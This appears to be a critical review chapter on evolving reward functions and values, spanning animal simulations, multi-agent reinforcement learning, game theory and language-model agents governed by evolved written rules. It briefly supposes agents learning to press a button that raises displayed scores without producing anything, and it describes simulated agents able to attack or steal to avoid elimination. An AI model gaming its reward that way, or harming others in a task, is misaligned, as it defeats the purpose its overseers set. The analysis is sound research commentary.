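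Ackley and Littman's animals could sense their own health and energy, which determined whether they lived and reproduced, so useful goals were easy to evolve. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, asked whether motives would evolve without such obvious clues. They argue that some evaluation has to be innate, because an animal that learned what to value would need another evaluation to guide that learning, and so on without end.

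Their abstract worlds each had 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and four actions that led from one state to another. An agent received only the number of its current state in binary, with no information about which states raised its fitness. In the learning versions, an inherited network evaluated the result of each action and trained the part of the agent that chose actions. Populations of 60 evolved for hundreds of generations, with ten runs for each combination of world and agent design.

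Learning reliably improved performance in only one of the three worlds. In that world, states 0, 4, 8 and 12 raised fitness and states 1, 5, 9 and 13 lowered it, so the last two binary digits of a state's number were enough to tell good from bad. Choosing an action was harder because the actions that led to a good state varied: only action 1 from state 1, action 0 or 3 from state 5, and action 2 from state 9. A genome could easily encode which states were worth reaching but not how to reach them, which is probably why it helped to inherit the goals and learn the actions.

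In one of the other worlds, evolution could find good actions directly, so learning helped less. In the third world, fitness depended on the remainder when the state number was divided by three, which is hard for a small network to compute from binary digits. Agents that learned also lost fitness through their early mistakes, because fitness was averaged over their whole lives.

When motives evolved successfully, they were fairly accurate but systematically distorted, and the distortions often helped. For instance, an agent that considers only the immediate result of an action might benefit from a motive that overrates a neutral state from which it can easily reach good ones. A perfectly accurate motive would give it no reason to enter that neutral state.

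### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this observation into a definition. For a given learner, the optimal reward function is

*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

where *h* is the history of one whole life in which the agent learns from *r*, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life. The average, E, covers all the environments in which the agent might find itself, as well as the luck of each life. Fitness itself, paid out step by step, is one of the candidates for *r*. The optimal reward therefore can't do worse than a reward equal to fitness, and Singh and colleagues looked for cases where it does better.

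In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one life to the next. Eating kept hunger away for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

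Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave the agent these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, although thirst by itself has no effect on fitness. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so it prevents a loss of about 0.4 in reward, slightly less than the reward for a meal.

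Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Under some reward functions, the agent spent far more time free of thirst but ate too little.

With a reward only for eating, the agent would still learn to drink if it lived long enough in an unchanging world. But it would first have to discover that drinking makes a later meal possible, and then propagate that value back along the path from the food to the water. The thirst penalty makes drinking immediately rewarding, so the agent only has to learn where the water is.

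The second experiment had two boxes in random corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step right after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life.

The best reward function for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box had just been opened and −0.05 otherwise. This made the agent play with empty boxes, running back and forth between them, so it already knew what to do when the food arrived. An agent with the best fitness-based reward received −0.01 in every hungry state and had to start learning about boxes at step 10,000. It mostly ended up waiting beside a single box, although it could have walked to the other in fewer than the ten steps a box typically stayed open.

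In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues added a case where longer learning would not have helped. A bird had to find a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The bird could see a worm only from the same square. It planned as if a worm's location depended only on what it could currently observe, so it kept expecting food where it had found it before.

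Its reward combined two terms:

reward = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/*c*)

where *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after two steps is worth 0.5 in the second term, and repeating it after 20 steps is worth 0.95.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (actions not taken recently) | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
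| Equal to fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about eating got stuck and hardly ate. The most successful bird weighted variety almost seven times as heavily as food. It had the same mistaken picture of the world, but its desire for variety made it leave places where it wrongly expected a worm.

This also shows why "shaping" rewards would not have been enough for the bird. In reinforcement learning, these extra rewards speed up learning without changing which policy is best, and their influence fades as the agent learns. Elfwing and colleagues had evolved shaping rewards for their food-gathering agents. The bird needed a lasting change to its reward function because its senses and its way of planning never improved.

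In these experiments, Singh and colleagues searched a list of possible rewards instead of evolving them in the ordinary sense. They searched almost exhaustively in the first two experiments and gave each reward the learning settings that suited it best. They also chose what a reward could depend on, and in the second experiment they included the state of the boxes so that a reward for playing with them was possible. The results show which of the available rewards selection would favour, but a real population might get stuck before it found them.

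### Food, effort and poison

Two studies by Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya let reward functions evolve through births and deaths, without a list or a score. In Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, agents moved around a walled area and ate food to keep up their energy. Those with more energy lived longer and had more offspring. Each child inherited two weights from its parent, with random changes:

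reward = *w*_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × *w*_act × (effort of moving)

As one would expect, the weight on food evolved to be positive, rather like pleasure. The weight on effort evolved to be either slightly negative or strongly positive, although one would expect a negative weight, rather like fatigue, because moving uses energy. Agents with a strongly positive weight were rewarded for movement itself, and some were too active to forage efficiently. They may have survived because an agent that keeps moving runs into food even before it has learned to look for it.

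When food was scarcer or the experimenters moved it periodically, the rewards evolved to put less weight on effort. When there was too much food, the rewards stopped evolving.

In further experiments, some food contained only a fifth of the usual energy, or was poisonous and removed 0.4 units of energy. The weights for these foods were less stable than the weight for normal food. Selection on a weight is only as strong as the weight's effect on survival and reproduction, and that effect may be small for a mildly harmful food that agents can compensate for.

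### Prey that learned to like predators

The later study, Kanagawa and Doya (2025, revised 2026), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added a second species. Up to 450 prey ate plants, and up to 50 predators ate prey. Both species inherited four reward weights:

reward = *w*_eat × (items eaten) + 0.01 × *w*_act × (effort) + 0.1 × *w*_prey × (nearness of prey) + 0.1 × *w*_pred × (nearness of predators)

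Nearness ranges from 0, when nothing is in range, to 1, at contact. For a prey animal, a negative *w*_pred acts as a fear of predators. With a weight of −20, each step with a predator at a nearness of 0.5 gives a reward of −1. A positive *w*_prey acts as a liking for the company of other prey. All the weights started close to zero, so the first animals had hardly any preferences.

Every newborn started with a random neural network and inherited nothing that its parent had learned. A fearful newborn had to learn how to escape. Its distance sensors covered only the 120 degrees in front of it, so it could also end the unpleasant signal by turning its back, whether or not that saved it.

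Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation with five random seeds, for 10.24 million steps each. This was enough for about 500 generations of prey, but only about 50 of predators. In all five runs, both species evolved a positive reward for eating and prey evolved a positive reward for movement.

In three of the runs, most prey evolved a fear of predators. In the other two, most prey evolved to find the sight of predators rewarding, and the prey also evolved a strong liking for each other. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have protected these prey enough that they didn't need individual fear. The predators in the same two runs had little or no liking for the sight of prey, perhaps because the prey came to them anyway.

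In one of the three fearful runs, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through, one for each strategy. The first mostly liked predators and formed larger groups. The second disliked both predators and other prey, and turned away more sharply when a predator was close. The fearful lineage overtook the sociable one between 8 and 9 million steps.

The sociable strategy may therefore have been disappearing in that run. All five runs contained prey with positive and negative weights on predators, and population sizes rose and fell over periods of roughly a million steps. A different attitude might have become the most common in some runs if the simulations had continued. Five runs are too few to estimate how often a liking for predators would evolve.

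The other experiments changed one feature of the world at a time:

| Change | What one might expect | What evolved in prey |
|---|---|---|
| Predators with larger mouths, which catch prey more easily | More fear | More fear, and more liking for company |
| More food, which supported more predators | More fear | Less fear, with most prey attracted to predators |
| Less food | Less fear, because there were fewer predators | Little change in fear, but less liking for company |
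| Pitfalls in place of predators | Fear of pitfalls | Attraction to pitfalls in all five runs |

An animal that fell into a pitfall lost 10 units of energy, as much as it gained from ten items of food. But food accumulated around the pitfalls, and productive foragers could survive three or four falls. Many of the animals died close to pitfalls, yet those that stayed away missed too much food.

The list of possible rewards probably contributed to this result. The genome had one weight for being near a pitfall and no separate weight for falling in, so animals could not evolve to like being near the edge while hating to fall, which might have worked better. Kanagawa and Doya think that predators produced fear more readily because they hunt, kill and multiply, and pitfalls do none of these. The pitfalls differed from predators in all these ways and in where the food was, so the experiment can't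 show which difference mattered.

Predators' values were no easier to predict. Those with small mouths evolved a strong reward for eating, but many with large mouths evolved a negative one. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint kept them from wiping out their prey. In one run, large-mouthed predators had high rewards for eating and for seeing prey. Soon afterwards, the prey population collapsed and the predators died out. Alternatively, large-mouthed predators may have caught enough prey by bumping into them that selection hardly acted on their reward for eating.

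Extinctions also affect the comparison between worlds, because Kanagawa and Doya left out runs in which a species died out. In the world with the most food, only 5 of the 13 runs remained. The values reported for that world come from those five runs, and populations in the other eight may have evolved quite different values.

A prediction based only on the fact that predators kill prey would have matched the typical attitude in three of the five original runs, and a similar prediction about pitfalls would have been wrong in every run. Selection acts on the number of offspring, which depends on what an animal learns from all its rewards together. A liking for predators can be harmless or even useful in an animal that also likes company, and its effect depends on what the predators have evolved to want. Predicting a value would therefore require knowing the danger, what lies near it, how the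 animals learn and what other values they inherit.

### Reward functions written by language models

In robotics, reward functions are usually programs that engineers write and adjust by hand. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which the language model GPT-4 writes them. GPT-4 read the code of a simulated task and proposed 16 reward functions. The system trained a controller on each one and measured how well it did the task. It then gave GPT-4 the best reward function and a summary of the training results, and GPT-4 wrote the next 16. After five rounds, Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

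Two systems from 2024 extended the idea. DrEureka also had the language model choose how much to vary the simulated physics during training, and produced a controller that let a real four-legged robot balance on a yoga ball. REvolve kept several populations of reward functions and used a language model to combine and alter them. People compared videos of the trained agents, and their preferences determined each reward function's fitness. This is useful for tasks that are hard to score with a formula, such as driving well.

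Like the experiments of Singh and colleagues, these systems use a task score in the outer loop and a different reward in the inner one. But a trained robot generally stops learning when it goes into use, so the reward function influences it only during training. Kanagawa and Doya's animals, in contrast, continued to learn from their reward functions until they died.

### What learning in every life costs

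The fitness of a reward function can't be measured until an agent has learned from it, so each candidate in the outer loop requires its own inner loop of training. In Batali and Grundy's experiments, an agent with innate behaviour could be scored after meeting each of the 16 states once. A learning agent met each state several hundred times, so its evaluation took several hundred times as long.

Singh and colleagues compared 54,000 reward functions for the boxes. Trying each one in a single life of 10,000 steps takes 540 million steps. Averaging over 200 lives, the number they used for their reported results, would take 108 billion steps, and repeating this for different learning settings would take several times more. Each reward function had only seven numbers, one for each situation. Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, with four weights per animal, took about 40 hours on a computer with an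 Nvidia A100 processor.

Simulating shorter lives would take less computation but change which rewards evolve, because it would favour those that help agents learn something quickly. The reward for playing with empty boxes would look useless in a test that ended before the food arrived. Proposing better candidate rewards also saves computation. Eureka needed only 80 training runs per search because GPT-4 could already propose sensible rewards.

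Evolving a reward function is easiest to justify, given the extra effort, when the same things stay good but the way to get them varies. Two boxes can occupy the four corners in six ways, and the same reward function worked for all of them because each agent learned its own route. A fixed route would have suited only one arrangement, and a fixed policy of searching every corner would have kept wasting time on the empty ones. If the boxes had never moved, evolving the route directly would have taken less effort, and the Baldwin effect might eventually have made a learned route innate anyway.

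An inherited reward function is less helpful when what is good for an animal changes, as when the blue berries became nourishing, because only selection over later generations can correct it. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried to speed up this correction by letting experience alter the values that parents pass on. The simulated creatures, called Ents, live in a world with plants, other Ents and several kinds of goods they can exchange. Each Ent inherits from its mother a set of reward weights and, for each weight, an expectation of how much reward it will bring over time. When an Ent becomes a mother, it passes on weights and expectations adjusted to its own experience, which is a form of Lamarckian inheritance.

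The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its initial rewards had encouraged. It also strengthened a beneficial behaviour and responded appropriately to new objects in its world. Bailey set no goal for the population, and success meant avoiding extinction. But Bailey did write the rule that turns a mother's experience into her offspring's values, and a designer using this system has to get that rule right. For example, if the rule increased the weight on whatever had recently brought more reward than expected, a run of good luck near a pitfall could make the next generation value pitfalls more.

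## Evolving selfish and altruistic motives in groups

The simulated animals in the previous section evolved motives that mostly affected their own survival. An altruistic motive, which leads an agent to help others to its own detriment, is harder to explain, because the helper should have fewer offspring. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such motives could evolve in groups of agents that learn during their lives.

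### Two games with apples

Five agents play together on a grid for 1,000 steps and get a point for each apple they collect. In the first game, Cleanup, the apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate body of water. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and above a certain level none grow. The game starts above that level, so an agent has to leave the field and clean. Cleaning earns no points, but all five agents can collect the apples that grow as a result.

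In the second game, Harvest, apples grow back faster if other apples are nearby, and a patch that players have picked bare never recovers. Each player gains by picking quickly, but if everybody does so, the apples soon run out. In both games, a player can also give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points.

The agents learned by reinforcement learning from the reward

reward = own points + *u*(*f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃, *f*₄, *f*₅)

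where each *f* is a running total of one player's recent points, with the agent's own total always first. Older points gradually fade, so an apple counts half as much after 27 steps. The function *u* is a tiny neural network, the reward network, whose 14 numbers evolve. Depending on those numbers, an agent could find it rewarding when others collect apples, or unpleasant, or could be indifferent.

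Fitness depended only on points, so the reward agents learned from could differ from their fitness, as in the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues. Agents played for four million steps between changes to their reward networks, so they had time to learn from each version before selection acted on it. Offspring also inherited what their parents had learned.

### Three ways to form a group

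Wang and colleagues compared three arrangements. Under random matching, each agent had its own reward network, and selection depended on that agent's own points. Under assortative matching, agents played with others that had recently been about as cooperative as they had. The measure of cooperativeness in Cleanup was the time an agent had spent cleaning in its last game, and in Harvest it was how far the agent had scored below the group's average.

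In the third arrangement, the reward networks formed a separate population. For each game, the program drew one network and gave it to all five players, who were matched at random. Reward networks reproduced according to the group's total points, while the agents' policies still reproduced according to each agent's own points.

| Reward network | Matching | Group's points in Cleanup | Group's points in Harvest |
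|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

A group scores 400 in Harvest if everyone picks as fast as possible. Individual reward networks had little effect without assortative matching, which had no effect without a reward network. The shared reward networks also did as well as a fairness reward that researchers designed by hand in 2018.

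In another version, the network's inputs were the players' forecasts of their future points. This generally worked less well and was less stable, probably because the forecasts were useless until the players had learned to make them.

### Why individual selection removes altruism

Suppose that each cleaner adds ten apples, which the five players share equally, and misses five apples while cleaning. If all five clean, each gets 10 − 5 = 5 apples. If one of them stops, it gets 8 and the other four get 3 each. If nobody cleans, everybody gets 0.

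A player scores 3 points more by not cleaning, whatever the others do. A reward network that makes a player clean therefore lowers that player's score by 3 points a game, and under random matching the benefits of cleaning go to cleaners and non-cleaners alike. Selection removes the network, even though everyone in the population then scores 0.

Assortative matching changes this because the benefits of cleaning go mainly to other cleaners. In the example, cleaners who meet only cleaners get 5 points each, and the rest get 0. Sharing one network has a similar effect, because no player can have a more selfish reward than its partners. A network that makes all its players clean gets credit for 25 points a game.

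Sharing one network among the players probably matters more here than scoring it by the group's total. If all five players have the same network, their average score is a fifth of the total, so selecting on either should favour the same networks. Wang and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

### When others can see a preference

Economists have studied this problem in theory since the early 1990s, using what they call the indirect evolutionary approach. Players act on their preferences, but their material payoffs, which may differ from what they prefer, determine which preferences spread. Preferences correspond to the reward function and payoffs to fitness.

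Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same points as in Axelrod's experiments. A selfish player always defects. Now imagine a player who feels guilty about exploiting a cooperator, as if it had lost 3 points. Its preferences are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

A guilt-prone player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, it defects against selfish players, and both get 1. Two guilt-prone players can settle on cooperation and get 3 each. They give up the chance to earn 5, but selfish players never earn 5 either, because nobody cooperates with them. Guilt-prone players therefore earn more on average, and guilt spreads.

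A player who values its partner's points as much as its own always cooperates, because cooperating raises the joint total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. A selfish partner therefore takes 5 points and leaves it with 0, whether or not preferences are visible.

If preferences are hidden and players meet at random, guilt loses its advantage. Let *q* be the share of guilt-prone players, and suppose they all cooperate. They average 3*q* points, while selfish players average 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 4*q* + 1, which is always more. Selfish players therefore spread. Once they make up more than half the population, guilt-prone players expect to meet so many defectors that they prefer to defect too. Everybody then gets 1 point, so selection no longer favours either type, and some players may remain prone to guilt while behaving like the selfish ones.

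Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved more general results for large populations in which pairs meet at random and play a symmetric game with a finite number of moves. According to the summary in Wang and Wu's *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), only efficient outcomes can survive if preferences are perfectly visible, whereas self-interested behaviour is robust if preferences are completely hidden. Much the same holds when preferences are almost perfectly visible or almost completely hidden.

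The preferences agents show must also be their real ones. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that results of this kind are vulnerable to mimics, who appear to have a taste for cooperation and then defect. In its model, the abilities to detect and fake preferences evolve along with the preferences. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their assortative matching because the program measured how cooperative each agent had been.

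### When like meets like

Hidden preferences can also survive if players tend to meet others of their own type, for example because they interact with relatives or people from the same place. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) measure this tendency with an index σ, which is 0 if players meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and a few players who always cooperate appear among defectors. About half the time, a cooperator meets another cooperator and gets 3 points, and otherwise it gets 0. It averages 1.5 points, more than the defectors' 1, even though it can't tell whom it is facing.

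The preference that Alger and Weibull found to be stable has two parts:

utility = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*)

The selfish part, π(*x*, *y*), is the player's payoff from doing *x* when the partner does *y*. The other part, π(*x*, *x*), is what the player would get if everybody did *x*. The weight κ, the degree of morality, is stable when it equals σ. Players with this weight already behave in the way that would give a rare newcomer the highest payoff, so a newcomer who behaves differently can't do better.

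In a working paper version, Alger and Weibull (2012) applied this to a one-round prisoner's dilemma. With the points used here, players never cooperate if σ is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. Between those values, they cooperate with probability (4σ − 1)/(1 + σ), which is 67% when σ is 0.5.

The result assumes a large population that interacts in pairs. It also assumes that players know how common each type is but not which type they have met, and that σ is fixed from outside the model. When reward networks were shared, all the players in a game had the same one. This was an extreme case of like meeting like, so σ was in effect 1 for reward networks, even though the policies met at random.

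Even the moral part of this preference is not altruism, because it does not include the partner's payoff. Selection also does not favour it over other preferences that lead to the same behaviour. A player with a plain urge to cooperate 67% of the time would do equally well. Alger and Weibull show that, under certain conditions, evolving hidden preferences produces the same behaviour as evolving strategies directly. Their theory therefore predicts players' behaviour better than their values.

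Wang and Wu let players choose their partners, so these choices determine how often players of the same type meet. They assume that any two players who would both be better off together can leave their current partners and agree on how to play. When players can see each other's preferences, one type that does well puts efficient play first and its own payoff second. If preferences are hidden, this type can lose out, because a player who proposes a new partnership can't be sure who will accept.

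Another type succeeds in both cases. It cares only about interactions with its own kind, and in those it tries to maximise the joint payoff. Wang and Wu call it parochial and describe it as group-level selfishness. Such players would be generous to one another but have no reason to help anyone else.

### Prisoner's dilemma players with changeable objectives

Finocchiaro and Mathias (2017), in *Social Trends in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gave each of 60 players two objectives. The players had 70-gene tables like Axelrod's and played 150 rounds against each other. There were four pairs of objectives:

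| Type | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Raise own score | Lower the opponent's score |
| Communal | Raise own score | Raise the opponent's score |
| Cooperative | Raise own score | Cooperate mutually as often as possible |
| Selfless | Raise the opponent's score | Cooperate mutually as often as possible |

When players could change objectives, the population typically converged on one or two pairs. When two pairs survived, they usually complemented each other, as selfless and communal players do. The two-page paper does not report how often each pair survived.

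Each player's fitness depended on its own objectives, and some objectives are easier to achieve than others, so the results don't show that selflessness beats selfishness on equal terms. For example, a selfless player can raise its opponent's score by cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Finocchiaro and Mathias found that selfless players were also typically the most successful by their own standards against a set of classic strategies.

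In a later paper, *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Finocchiaro and Mathias kept each player's objectives fixed during evolution, then compared all the players by the same measure, their own points. Of 65 kinds of player, the best was cooperative, as were six of the top 15. But when 5% of moves were flipped at random, the top five had all evolved under selfish objectives. Selecting for cooperation can produce players that score well for themselves, at least when no moves are flipped.

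In both experiments, the objectives affected only which players reproduced. A player looked up its next move in its table (or, in some versions of the later experiment, used another fixed rule) and, like Axelrod's reciprocators, learned nothing. Its objectives were part of the fitness function and not values in the sense used here, because they did not influence its choices.

### Capture the Flag

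*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) evolved rewards for a game in which cooperation and self-interest hardly conflict. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends it home and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

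Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a single result after 4,500 actions gave too little guidance. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each of 30 agents its own reward weights for 13 events. These included the agent's own successes and failures, as well as a teammate's actions, such as picking up or capturing the flag. In the outer loop, agents that were likely to lose copied the networks and reward weights of stronger ones, with occasional changes.

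During training, the weight on picking up the opponents' flag fell, while the weights on tagging an opponent and on preventing opposing captures doubled. The trained agents beat strong human players, with a pair of agents capturing 16 more flags on average than a pair of humans.

All 30 agents found a teammate's capture rewarding, but this came from the design rather than from evolution. The designers made the starting weight positive for every event that helps the team and negative for every event that harms it. Mutations only made a weight 20% larger or smaller, so no weight could change sign. Selection could therefore change how much an agent valued a teammate's success, but could not make the agent dislike it.

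Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together, so rewarding an agent for a teammate's capture helps that agent's own fitness. In Cleanup, by contrast, a player that helps the others falls behind them. The Capture the Flag agents dropped cooperative behaviour that stopped being useful. Midway through training they followed teammates very often, but later they mostly stopped and defended their home base more.

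### Altruistic values or useful rewards?

The best evidence for an altruistic value comes from Cleanup. Wang and colleagues examined the evolved networks and concluded that it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards intrinsically rewarding. The networks took only points as input, so they could not have rewarded cleaning itself. If an agent's values are whatever it finds rewarding as it learns, these agents valued other players' gains.

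The results in Harvest are less clear. The network's two output weights evolved to be large and opposite in sign, so another player's gains could apparently raise or lower an agent's reward, depending on the situation. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kept other players from picking too many apples. Such a reward may protect the group's food supply without making agents value others' success in general.

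A better test would use untrained agents, because agents that have already learned to clean may keep cleaning out of habit. Experimenters could give the untrained agents the evolved reward network and a new game, where helping requires a different action and earns the helper no points. For example, an agent could hold a gate open so that others can reach the apples, while getting none itself. If others' gains are rewarding to the agent, it should learn to hold the gate open. If the experimenters then changed the game so that the apples made the other players lose points, it should learn to keep the gate shut.

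The experiment would also need a control in which the reward network receives other players' scores from an unrelated game. If agents still learned to hold the gate open, the benefit to their companions could not be the reason. Wang and colleagues gave the network perfect information about everyone's points. But if agents had a button that raised the displayed scores without producing any apples, they would learn to press it under the same reward.

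When guilt-prone and selfish players all defect, a simpler test can tell them apart. Each player chooses after learning that its partner has cooperated. The guilt-prone player would then cooperate, and the selfish one would still defect.

In Capture the Flag, an agent's reward has a positive weight for captures by its own team and a negative weight for captures by its opponents. An agent could therefore learn to help a teammate capture a flag even in a match that was already lost. But if the experimenters moved that teammate to the other side, the player's captures would reduce the agent's reward, and the agent would have no reason to keep helping.

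## Evolving written principles for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can inherit its values as text, like the forager that inherited a sentence about berries. People can read this text more easily than a list of reward weights, and another language model can mutate it by rewriting it. In the main experiments so far, though, the evolved principles became something close to a list of moves.

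### Personalities as genes

In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) gave each of 30 prisoner's dilemma players a personality description of about ten words, such as "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success." The language model Llama 2 read the description and chose a move for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. The player then followed this table of moves. To mutate a personality, the program randomly chose whether the model would rephrase the description to sound a little more cooperative or a little more selfish.

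Over 15 runs of 1,000 generations, players cooperated in 31% of their moves on average. In a control experiment where the table itself was the genome and mutation flipped one or two of its moves, cooperation averaged 50%. Populations of sentences tended to stay the same for long periods and then change abruptly, since a few new words can alter many moves at once. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) applied the method to a game about cheating and punishing cheats, and found that the outcome depended on the personalities in the starting pool.

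The lower level of cooperation may have more to do with Llama 2 than with personalities. Even the most cooperative of the seven starting sentences led the model to cooperate in only about 70% of histories. The effect of a written genome always depends on the model prompted with it. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, also got different levels of cooperation from different models.

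### Rules for six agents

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Ujwal Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved whole sets of rules. (A different Kumar led the Core War study.) Such a set is called a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles. Here the team only put the rules in the agents' prompts and did not change any weights.

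Six agents spend 40 turns on a 6 × 6 grid. Three gather wood for a shelter, and the other three gather stone and gems for a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it and can take one action per turn, such as move, gather, deposit, send a message, attack or steal. Every ten turns, a mechanism called the Overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so an agent can save itself by harming a rival.

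The fitness of a rule set is

*S* = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with negative results counted as 0. Productivity is the average progress on the two projects, survival is the share of agents alive at the end, and conflict rises with the number of attacks and thefts until it reaches 1 at ten. The Overseer always removes four agents, so at most a third survive and the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.6.

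The search started from three hostile rules, which were to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and look after oneself. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both controlled the agents and rewrote the rules. Each new rule set played two games. The main run had three islands of ten rule sets each, which exchanged their best members every five iterations, and a MAP-Elites grid to preserve variety. After 30 iterations, Kumar and colleagues compared the best rule set with three others over ten games each:

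| Rules | Score | Productivity | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile starting rules | 0.000 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

Survival was 33% under all but the hostile rules, so productivity accounts for nearly all of the evolved set's lead. But the productivity figures are hard to reconcile with the published rules of the game. The two projects need 300 units in total, and agents gather one unit per turn. Because the Overseer removes agents during the game, the six agents have only 180 turns between them, and they must spend some of those moving and depositing. Either agents sometimes gathered more than one unit per turn or productivity measured something else.

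The comparison with Claude's rules is also less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude had full knowledge of the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without the scoring formula and adds that there is no explicit winner. A model that saw the evolving rules' scores rewrote those rules dozens of times. A better baseline would give Claude the formula and the same number of attempts, then keep its best set of rules.

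### One island or three

Kumar and colleagues credit the three islands with keeping the search out of dead ends. Their evidence is five runs:

| Islands | Best score in each run |
|---|---|
| One | 0.255, 0.364, 0.536 |
| Three | 0.530, 0.577 |

The best single-island run beat one of the two three-island runs. If the number of islands made no difference, the three-island runs would still rank this high or higher 20% of the time. Three islands also produce three times as many rule sets per iteration, according to the published pseudocode. However, the three-island run that reached 0.530 stopped after only 11 iterations, having tested about as many rule sets as a full single-island run. This is the best evidence for islands, but it comes from one run. An early attempt with five islands and heavy migration converged prematurely.

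More runs could easily change the results. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compared three strategies for evolutionary search with language models and found that their ranking depended on the budget. On one task, the strategy that ranked last when each was run once ranked first when each was run forty times. A run of Kumar and colleagues' search cost $50 to $100, so many laboratories could have afforded a few dozen.

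### Principles that became instructions

The evolved set has seven rules in order of priority. Five of them amount to this table:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Carrying something the team needs | Deposit it immediately |
| Empty-handed on a square with a needed resource | Gather it |
| Neither of these | Move towards the resource the team lacks most |
| On a square with two or more needed resources | Announce it |
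| Not attacked this turn | Don't attack or steal |

The other two require agents to keep their deposits above those of the lowest teammate and to pass on any surplus. The top rule, "Deposit first", appeared at iteration 23, when the best score rose from 0.517 to 0.577, and it makes sense only in a game with deposits. Although the search was over principles, it returned something close to a policy, much like Axelrod's table of histories and moves. The language model still has to work out how to reach the stone, but the rules leave it little to decide about what matters.

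This is partly because the search used only one game. The rewriting prompt also contributed, because it always included questions about whether the rules were specific enough and whether agents were wasting turns. Kumar and colleagues conclude that concrete rules work better than abstract principles. But their "helpful, harmless, honest" set also included an instruction to share information about resources, in a game where sending a message uses up a turn. One agent holding wood announced its find instead of depositing it. An equally abstract set that encouraged silence might have done much better.

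The claim that cooperation was discovered and not prescribed needs a similar qualification. Conflict could lower a rule set's score by 0.2 points, and the rewriting model received the conflict rate before each rewrite. It removed the conflict in the first iteration. The last evolved rule includes the reason: "Minimizing conflict protects score." The "harmless" rule had prevented conflict just as completely. The search did find a way to deliver resources faster, partly through the surprising finding that agents did better when they hardly talked.

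Peace might have evolved without the penalty for conflict, because agents must survive to build anything, and none survived under the hostile rules. Testing this would require removing conflict from both the score and the rewriting prompt, then repeating the search. The experimenters tried other weights only to rank finished rule sets, and always kept a penalty of at least 0.1.

### Rivals that ignored each other

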